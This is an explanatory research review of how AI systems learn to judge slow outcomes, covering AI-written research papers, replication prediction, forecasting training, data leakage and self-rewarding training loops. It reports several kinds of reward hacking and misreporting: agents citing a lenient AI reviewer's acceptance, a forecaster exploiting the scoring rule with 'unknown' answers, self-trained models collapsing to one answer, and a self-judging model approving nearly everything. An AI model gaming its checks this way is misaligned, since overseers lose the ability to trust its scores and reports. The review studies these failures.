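Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, whose answers weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data the model was built for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing credits to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as they would when reviewing for a conference.

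The agents did all the engineering without human help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing problems with rented computers. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents also had AI reviewers: a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, and outside tools. The copy's final review raised many of the same objections that the original authors did.

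| Paper | Original authors' objection | Final AI self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were the easiest possible case |
| Personas | A measure might be circular | A fixed word list might measure topic instead of wordiness |
| Tables | A few failed signals don't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish the negative result |
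| Tables | The work largely repeated two named papers | The result largely confirmed what people already expected |

The authors mainly added a sense of which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed the poor choice of data among many minor concerns, so the agents gave them all similar weight. The AI self-review usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the authors rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. When the reviews were negative, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again with a better experiment.

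Two cases are too few to prove much. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, both papers would fail 49% of the time. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but it reused the second research question. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Because both papers were bad, the results also can't distinguish an AI reviewer with good judgement from one that rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test more papers with newer models.

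The authors could give their verdicts as soon as they had studied the papers. Other researchers with unpublished work could provide more such verdicts, so experts' limited time would restrict the training data more than waiting for results would. But the labels would still record experts' opinions of a paper, which could be wrong about whether its findings hold up.

### Learning which findings replicate

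Replication is a much slower test. SCORE researchers repeated studies behind 274 claims from 164 papers, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. Each result required a new study, so replication labels are scarce.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained their models on 402 replication results. Of these, 252 came from psychology and 99 from economics. The other 51 came from eight fields, including sociology (eight results) and health (four). Replacing the 89 results from SCORE with its full set of 274 and adding 41 from a later health project brings the total to 628, not counting smaller collections. The bound of about 40,000 labels in the public agency example was cautious, but a few hundred labels, most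 of them from two fields, is still very little.

People predicted the outcomes of SCORE's replications fairly well. Two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, by the best-performing measure for each. None of the three machine methods was consistently effective.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest to improve the machine predictions. It scored teams by the average squared difference between their predicted probabilities and the results (1 if the finding replicated and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives the following figures.

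| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth against lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% against 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% against 29% |

Teams in the second round could train on the results of the first, which also came from SCORE. This suggests that even 132 more relevant labels can help, although new teams also joined. The third round used studies of health behaviour, where fewer findings replicated, and many teams' predictions were too confident. The drop in performance suggests that what a model learns in one field may not carry over to another, though the round included few claims. The figures also slightly overstate the models' performance because they show each team's best set of predictions in each round. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round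 2 Results* calls for models that consistently score below 0.20 if automated prediction is to be a viable way to evaluate research.

Small tests can make a method look better than it is. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models simulate the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model reached an F1 of 77%. If that figure measures how well the model identified successful replications, predicting that every study would replicate would score 78%.

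Chakravorti and colleagues' models used 41 features of each paper and its background, including its statistics, authors, journal and funding. Each simulated trader started from one past replication and bet on new findings with similar features. People who had read the papers could trade in the same market. The researchers tested the market on 30 findings whose replication results weren't yet public, which is a good safeguard against leaked answers. In most fields, predictions with people added were as good as or better than the machine-only ones, but not in marketing or education. These differences are uncertain because there were only five findings per field.

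Models can predict replication to some extent, partly from features only indirectly related to whether the finding is true. Scarce labels make prediction harder, and the third round suggests that the patterns models learn can be fragile.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Published experiments supply far more examples than replications do. A test called BrainBench gives a model two versions of a neuroscience abstract that differ only in their results, which are real in one and plausible but false in the other. Labroots (2024) reports that 15 language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscience experts. The most expert people reached about 66%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that a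 model with extra training on neuroscience papers reached 86%.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 published field experiments in economics. The models were less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

These results are impressive, but a model's training data may have included the published experiments. Predicting what a paper reports is also different from predicting what is true. About half of the papers that SCORE tested didn't replicate, and a model could predict the original results of all of them without predicting which ones would fail to replicate. Testing models on unpublished results would address the first problem, and testing them on replication results would address the second.

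### Research judgement from citations

Citations also take years to accumulate, but researchers produce them in their normal work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to build 720,341 pairs of papers from similar fields and dates, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. That is more than a thousand pairs for every replication result counted above. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. A model had to choose correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time.

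| Test | 30-billion-parameter model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs ranked by ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs ranked by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training papers were from 2024 or earlier, and the improvement held on papers published after the original models' release, so the models can't simply have memorised those papers' citation counts. The improvement also held when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic or on closely matched topics. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics.

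These results count against the claim that models can't easily learn to judge slow outcomes. Citations take time to accumulate, but they are plentiful and cost little to collect, and the model learned to predict them well. Replication labels are also slow, and each one requires paying for a new study. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the first test without this training, which suggests that a general model can already judge citation potential well from its existing training.

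Tong and colleagues compared their model with other models, not with experienced researchers, and the training pairs left out papers with similar citation counts. The ICLR figure doesn't mean the model agrees with reviewers more than they agree with each other. The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.59. If the scores followed a bell curve, two such committees would put a random pair of papers in the same order about 70% of the time. The ICLR pairs were therefore probably easier than random ones.

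Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance. Papers from 2025 have had little time to collect them, so the test on those papers measures early popularity more than lasting value. Researchers may also cite a paper because its topic is fashionable, or because they think it is wrong. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) finds that a researcher's preferences can differ substantially from those of the wider community. If funders all relied on one model of the community's taste, they might miss ideas that only a few researchers would back.

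Tong and colleagues also used a small version of their judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers used an untrained judge for the training instead, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge having learned from citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so these results don't show whether the ideas work.

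### Authors who write for the verifier

SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, when their authors had little reason to write for a model that predicts replication. If journals began using such a model, authors would learn what raises a paper's score. Some respondents to the AAAI survey already worried that authors would write for the AI instead of improving their research.

The damage would depend on which features the model used. With almost no effort, an author can copy the wording of studies that replicated. Recruiting 2,000 participants instead of 50 is expensive, but it also makes a result more reliable, so a model that rewarded large samples could improve research if somebody checked that the participants existed. Authors can't easily change their reputation or funding, but a model that relied on those would penalise newcomers with good work. Tong and colleagues' judge is especially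 easy to game because it reads only the title and abstract, which an author can rewrite without changing the study.

In one small example of writing for a reviewer, Kirgis and colleagues' agents repeatedly revised their papers in response to AI reviews, but their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. That is encouraging, but these agents only revised their papers, whereas models in medicine that trained directly on a weak grader's scores learned to exploit its mistakes. The outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts also shows that an author who can choose between AI reviewers may find a lenient one.

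A journal could test for this before relying on a verifier's predictions. It could take papers whose replication results are known but weren't used in training, and have a language model rewrite them to raise their predicted chance of replicating, without changing the methods, data or results. If the rewritten papers that failed to replicate then scored as well as those that replicated, the verifier would be relying on features that authors can fake. The test uses existing replications, so the journal wouldn't have to wait years for new ones.

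## Checking forecasts and long-run decisions

Newspapers report how elections, court cases and companies' financial years turn out, so nobody has to run a new study to check a forecast about them, whereas testing whether a finding replicates requires one. A developer can easily collect thousands of these outcomes. Forecasting is therefore the best place to look for evidence that a model can learn to check whether a prediction comes true, and not only how well someone argued for it.

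### Turning old news into questions

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), from the company Lightning Rod Labs, describes a way to train a forecaster on real events without waiting for them:

1. A program freezes an archive of news at a past date, such as 1 October 2024.
2. Using only articles published by then, it writes a yes-or-no question about an event due to be settled later.
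3. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened. The program drops any question it can't settle with high confidence.
4. The model in training reads the question and the earlier articles, reasons about them and gives a probability.

Gemini is the learned verifier here, but its task is much easier than forecasting because it can look up the answer. It never sees the forecasts, so persuasive reasoning in them can't affect its labels, although the model being trained could still learn a consistent bias in Gemini's labels. Seven months of news supplied 5,120 training questions, whereas the public agency in the earlier example needed ten years to collect 1,000 outcomes.

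The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the same squared error that the replication contest used:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. As in that contest, lower is better and a constant 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second part, and the first part is zero only when p equals q. An honest probability therefore gets the lowest expected score, which is the best, and this makes the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has 0.30.

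Turtel and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score but trained on another proper scoring rule, the log score. For a forecast probability p, the reward is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If an event doesn't happen, a 99% forecast receives −4.6 and a 70% forecast receives −1.2. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

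Training a model on the outcome of a single question can reward the wrong forecasts. Suppose the sensible estimate is 40%, the model's four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Training then favours 60% and 80%. This bias balances out only over many similar questions, most of which resolve the other way. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single result can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

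The researchers tested the trained model on 500 new questions from the same program and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
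| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. But the untrained model barely beat a constant forecast of 50% on the Brier score and did worse than it on the log score, so some of the gain probably came from learning to make less confident forecasts. A constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened would be harder to beat than 50%. If that share were 23%, for instance, always forecasting 23% would match the trained model's Brier score of 0.179. The study compares the model with other language models, but not with a forecast of this kind.

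Other work suggests the method has wider uses. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) takes the risks that companies disclose to American regulators and labels each by whether later filings report that it occurred. A small model trained on these labels outperformed leading general-purpose models. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) applies the method to monthly indexes of trade disruption. In both cases, the labels came from ordinary record-keeping. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model trained on about 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket also learned to gather its own evidence. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the running cost.

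Even a reward based on real events can have loopholes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model to answer questions with a name or other short answer and a confidence level. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model could answer "unknown" to a hard question with low confidence and lose very little. Adding a reward for correct answers cut "unknown" replies to about 4% and improved accuracy.

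### Later facts in earlier pages

Questions about the past are a fair test only if the forecaster can't see the answers. Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide them. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, at least one of the roughly 100 pages retrieved gave the answer directly. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

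On 93 questions with such leaks, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.108, low enough to make a mediocre forecaster look excellent.

Better filtering reduces leaks of later facts but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of search results still contained later facts after strict filtering. If a forecaster reads 50 results for each question and leaks occur independently, about half of its questions will include at least one. Future-as-Label avoids live search but relies on publishers' dates, which can be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Copies of pages saved before the forecast date are safer. Leaks do more harm in training than in testing, because the reward teaches the model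 to look for them.

A model may also have memorised the answer from its training text. Telling it to ignore what it has memorised doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome and models whose training text didn't include it. Researchers often look for memorised answers by comparing scores on events before and after the end of a model's training data. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), this check fails because a model's knowledge also becomes outdated, so a model that has memorised nothing can still do worse on later events.

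### AI against the best human forecasters

Tests on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet avoid both problems. These tests usually compare AIs with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

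The claim of parity rests on an old human baseline. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time.

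Metaculus ran a more recent comparison between January and April 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with 20 points in the previous comparison, in 2025. As individuals, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. The two teams were close to level by the spring, and the Cup result is consistent with further progress since, though one tournament win proves little. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

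It is less clear how much of the judgement is the machine's own. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price for many questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 of these forecasters, human and machine, and found none that reliably beat the price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI matched the market and wrote in its reasoning that it had relied heavily on market trackers. A market price combines the judgement of many people, so a system that copies it can match the experts but still depends on them.

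### Horizons of years

Almost all of this evidence covers short periods. The questions in Future-as-Label resolved within days or weeks, and those in the Metaculus comparison within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons.

Models that forecast well at short range may not do so at long range. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones. GLM-5.3, a larger model without that training, scored lower on short horizons (48.9) but higher on long ones (57.4). *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) asked 28 models for ranges of possible values at increasing distances. More capable models were more accurate at the first horizon, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but less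 accurate by the seventh, with a correlation of −0.42. They followed the existing trend further upwards, which led to large errors when it broke. The interval around the −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal may be slight.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts people made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. Short-range results may therefore indicate which long-range forecasts deserve more trust. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

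Nobody has an equivalent record for AI. Fairly testing a model's 25-year forecasts on past events requires a model that knows nothing of the last 25 years. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes such a model as the ideal experiment. Building one would mean removing most of the text that makes current models capable. The alternative is to wait at least ten years for each set of results, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes.

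### When a thousand outcomes count as 92

Long-run outcomes also contain less information than their number suggests, because many share a cause. A recession can sink a hundred unrelated business plans in the same year. If n outcomes fall into clusters of m, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A thousand outcomes in clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or 92, independent outcomes. This is because the variance of an average shrinks more slowly when the items being averaged are positively correlated. Adding more decisions to the same ten clusters barely helps, since even a million outcomes would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

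The agency's ten years of records therefore support a weaker audit than they seemed to. With 92 independent decisions instead of a thousand, the interval around a measured correlation of 0.2 runs from about 0 to 0.39, so the agency could hardly tell a worthless score from a good one. It needs data from more separate periods, places or causes, and it has to wait for new recessions to occur.

The outcomes of news questions are also correlated. Many of the 5,120 questions in Future-as-Label were probably tied to the American election of November 2024. If the questions fell into clusters of 50 with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, they would provide about as much information as 870 independent questions. That is still enough to be useful, and a developer can add questions about new events every month.

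Forecasts of AI progress may be a real example of errors that share one cause. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. Some experts count all these misses as one large error, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others think the usual method of starting from historical rates fails in this field. A long list of misses isn't enough to tell which view is right if it amounts to only one or two independent observations.

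### The option that nobody took

Checking a plan requires comparing what will happen if people adopt it with what would happen otherwise. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

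A forecaster's correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. Suppose an agency gives emergency loans to hospitals, mostly ones already in trouble. The figures below are invented.

| Hospitals | Closed after a loan | Closed without a loan |
|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Healthy | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

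Loans reduce closures in both groups, yet hospitals with loans close more often overall. A model that learned only from the totals would forecast a 33% chance of closure with a loan and 18% without. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they would lead the agency to stop a programme that works. Recording which hospitals were in trouble solves the problem in this example, but in practice officials often choose for reasons they don't record. An AI forecaster can consider far more combinations of circumstances than a person can, and at least one company tries this, but no study has measured how well it works.

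More data of the same kind won't fill the gap, because the outcome of the rejected option never happens. Acting on a forecast can also change the result. If a verifier warns that a bridge will fail and engineers repair it, the records will show a false alarm. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite possibility of a self-fulfilling prediction, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

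The standard way to estimate what would have happened under a different option is to assign options at random and compare the results. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying a version of this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like. The experiment should show whether models can tell cause from coincidence when their answers can be checked, but nobody can replay decisions about a national pension system this way.

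### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

If real outcomes take too long, developers could try to predict them from something that arrives sooner. Ought tried a modest version of this in 2018 with researchers at Oxford. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a careful judgement might take an expert five hours. The team therefore planned to collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict the slow ones.

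*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks. In one, people judged whether a quantity, such as the weight of a blue whale, was above or below a given number. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with eight minutes in all and access to a search engine. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements.

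The researchers then hid most of the slow judgements from their models. In the harshest version, about 3% of the training examples included a slow judgement. The table shows the average squared error in predicting people's slow judgements.

| Method | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best simple model, all slow judgements available | 0.098 | 0.123 |
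| Same model, about 3% available | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Removing nearly all the slow labels made predictions only moderately worse, which is encouraging. But on political statements, even models trained on the full data barely beat a constant guess. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was seriously limited because quick and slow judgements were too similar, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and there were too few questions for a model to learn from their wording. Current language models know far more about the subjects and might do much better.

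The last row of the table matters more for long-run decisions. Always answering 50% would have predicted people's considered judgements better than giving the correct answer every time, because people were often unsure or wrong. The project aimed to predict what a person would think after more thought. Success would make process labels cheaper, but a model that predicted those judgements perfectly would reproduce people's errors about the world.

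### The drugs that passed the check

Medicine has long used early signs, called surrogate endpoints, to stand in for slow outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they reasonably expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested that expectation. The investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a working drug or take a placebo. In 1991, they reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

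Every patient in that comparison had passed the accepted check. The extra beats were a sign of heart damage, which the drugs did not repair, and the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but they stopped being a reliable guide once doctors suppressed them directly. A verifier trained on cardiologists' opinions in 1986 would have approved these prescriptions and agreed closely with other cardiologists. Choosing treatments by its score would have made patients worse off, and copying expert opinion more accurately would not have helped.

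The trial also shows that auditing a quick check need not take decades. The trial needed 89 deaths, fewer than the effective sample in the agency example, because the investigators assigned the treatment at random and the harm was large. An agency that randomly chose some lower-scoring plans to carry out could also start its audit with early results, if people care about those results for their own sake.

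One such audit doesn't show how the next case will turn out. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, whose early results had looked less worrying. They stopped that study in 1991, after more patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks on the drug than without it.

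## Verifiers trained on their own judgements

The arrhythmia trial exposed a bad medical check because it counted deaths, which did not depend on any cardiologist's opinion. Answer keys, proof checkers and expert grades can correct learned verifiers in a similar way, but experts can grade only some of what a model writes, and its proofs may eventually become too hard for them. Developers can then have the verifier label new work and train the next verifier on those labels, as DeepSeek did in the last two rounds of training its proof grader. Each verifier's mistakes then enter the next one's training data, where nothing distinguishes them from correct verdicts.

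The danger depends on which models change during training.

| Set-up | What training changes | How scores can rise without better work |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed verifier scores another model | Only the model that answers | The model learns to make errors that the verifier accepts |
| Developers retrain a verifier on its own labels | The verifier, between rounds | Accepted errors enter the labels, and the next verifier learns to approve them |
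| One model both answers and judges | Answers and judgements together | The model becomes a more lenient judge of its own answers |

A medical model learned to exploit its graders by only partly meeting their criteria. The graders were not updated during the model's training. Retraining them could have corrected that weakness, but only with labels from a source other than the graders themselves.

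### What repetition removes and what it keeps

Suppose a verifier checking a proof has a 30% chance of missing an arithmetic slip on each pass, independently of the other passes. The chance that eight passes all miss the slip is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%. But if the verifier never objects to changing the order of two infinite sums without justification, it will miss that fault however many passes it makes.

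Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 sound proofs, 900 proofs with a slip and 100 with the unjustified change of order, and raises no false alarms. A single pass approves about 370 of the faulty proofs. If the verifier instead checks each proof eight times and rejects it if any pass finds a fault, it approves only the 100 faulty proofs with the change of order, which it cannot detect. The labels are much better, but 9% of the proofs labelled "correct" now contain the same fault. Retraining on these labels trains the next verifier to accept that fault.

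Measured against the eight-pass labels, the old verifier missed 30% of faulty proofs in a single pass, while a new one that learned the labels perfectly would miss none. The developers would see only this improvement. The new verifier would actually miss 10% of these 1,000 faulty proofs, and further rounds of the same procedure would not change that rate.

More passes can still help with faults that the verifier detects only occasionally, provided the developers can discard the false alarms that also accumulate. If each pass has a 1% chance of detecting a fault, 300 passes have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

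Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for labels that come from voting. A model answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. On a question with two possible answers, suppose the model has a chance *a* of being right on each attempt. The probability that the majority of *m* attempts differs from the answer the model tends to give is at most

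e^(−2m(a − ½)²)

This falls quickly as *m* grows, which helps only if the model tends to be right. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 votes and 98% with 101. If the chance is 40%, those figures are 25% and 2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside information, developers generally can't tell which confident majorities are wrong. Their method addresses the sampling noise by making training more cautious on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 tests, but it isn't designed to correct a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time.

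### Self-rewarding models and majority votes

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta, describes an influential early version of the loop. The researchers first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-written answers and on examples of grading based on human rankings. The model then wrote and graded several answers to each new prompt, and the researchers trained it to favour those it had graded highest. Both its answers and its grading improved over three versions, although the answers improved less in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers stopped at the third version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would have continued.

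Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) later ran the loop for much longer, using majority votes instead of grades. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, they had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. After each update, the new model supplied the next votes, so the labels changed during training.

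At first, this worked about as well as training with an answer key. On two of three collections of problems, the self-trained model's best accuracy on separate test problems matched that of a model trained on the correct answers and was roughly double the original model's. On DAPO, the collection of harder problems that VeriGate also used, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually achieved. Its accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

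A simplified example shows how wrong labels can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 70 of 100 questions and 40% of the time on the other 30, for an average accuracy of 54%. Suppose also that its wrong answers to any given question are all the same. Rewarding agreement with the majority pushes the model towards always giving its most common answer, so it ends up right on all of the first 70 questions. Its accuracy rises to 70%, even though it now gets none of the 30 harder questions right. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes the same tendency under a majority-vote reward, with the probability of the model's most likely answer approaching 1 whether or not that answer is right.

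The collapse on DAPO went further, and the model began to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an ideal strategy under the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The same collapse happened on one of the easier collections when the researchers trained for more than two passes through the data.

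*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on majority votes, and proposes a more stable form of self-training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Training on those questions then makes the wrong answer more common in the next vote. To counter this, the paper gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an outside tool.

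Wrong labels do less damage while a model's mistakes are varied, which *TRUER* (2026) describes as a "lucky hit" effect. Suppose that of 32 answers, 10 give the same wrong result, 6 are right and 16 are wrong in various other ways. The majority label is wrong, but the 16 scattered mistakes still correctly receive zero reward, so half of the rewards are correct. Training on these rewards still makes the most common wrong answer more frequent, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes and lowers the share of correct rewards.

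### One model as author and judge

A majority vote always applies the same standard, agreement, but a model that judges its own work can also change how strictly it judges. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a required keyword. Fixed programs check the answers, so the researchers could compare the model's judgements of its own work with the programs' results.

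Each training prompt had a checklist, and the model's reward was the share of items that a verifier marked as met. When the same model wrote and judged the answers, with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The researchers call this an "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost every item whether or not the answer meets it.

They give two reasons for it. First, the model's answers and judgements come from the same training, so it is likely to overrate the kinds of answer it writes most easily. Second, both use the same adjustable parameters. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", and the model writes four bullet points but meets the other two requirements. The correct score is 2/3. The model can gain the missing third by writing three bullet points next time or by approving four, and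 training rewards both changes equally.

Keeping the judge fixed prevents the model from loosening its own standard, but it doesn't guarantee progress. In a separate comparison, a model trained for 200 steps with an unchanging copy of its starting version as the judge scored 73.8%, no better than at the start. With the same checklists, the score rose to 82.4% with a 20-billion-parameter model as the judge and to 84.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one.

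For the model that judges itself, Dash and colleagues combined several safeguards:

- The model also trains as a judge on labelled examples, in which the right verdict on each checklist item is known.
- It trains on verdicts about its own recent answers, but only where repeated judgements were consistent enough. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes say yes, and as unmet if at most 37.5% do.
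- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that did not pass the whole checklist.
- The model judges each item several times, which reduces random error in the reward.

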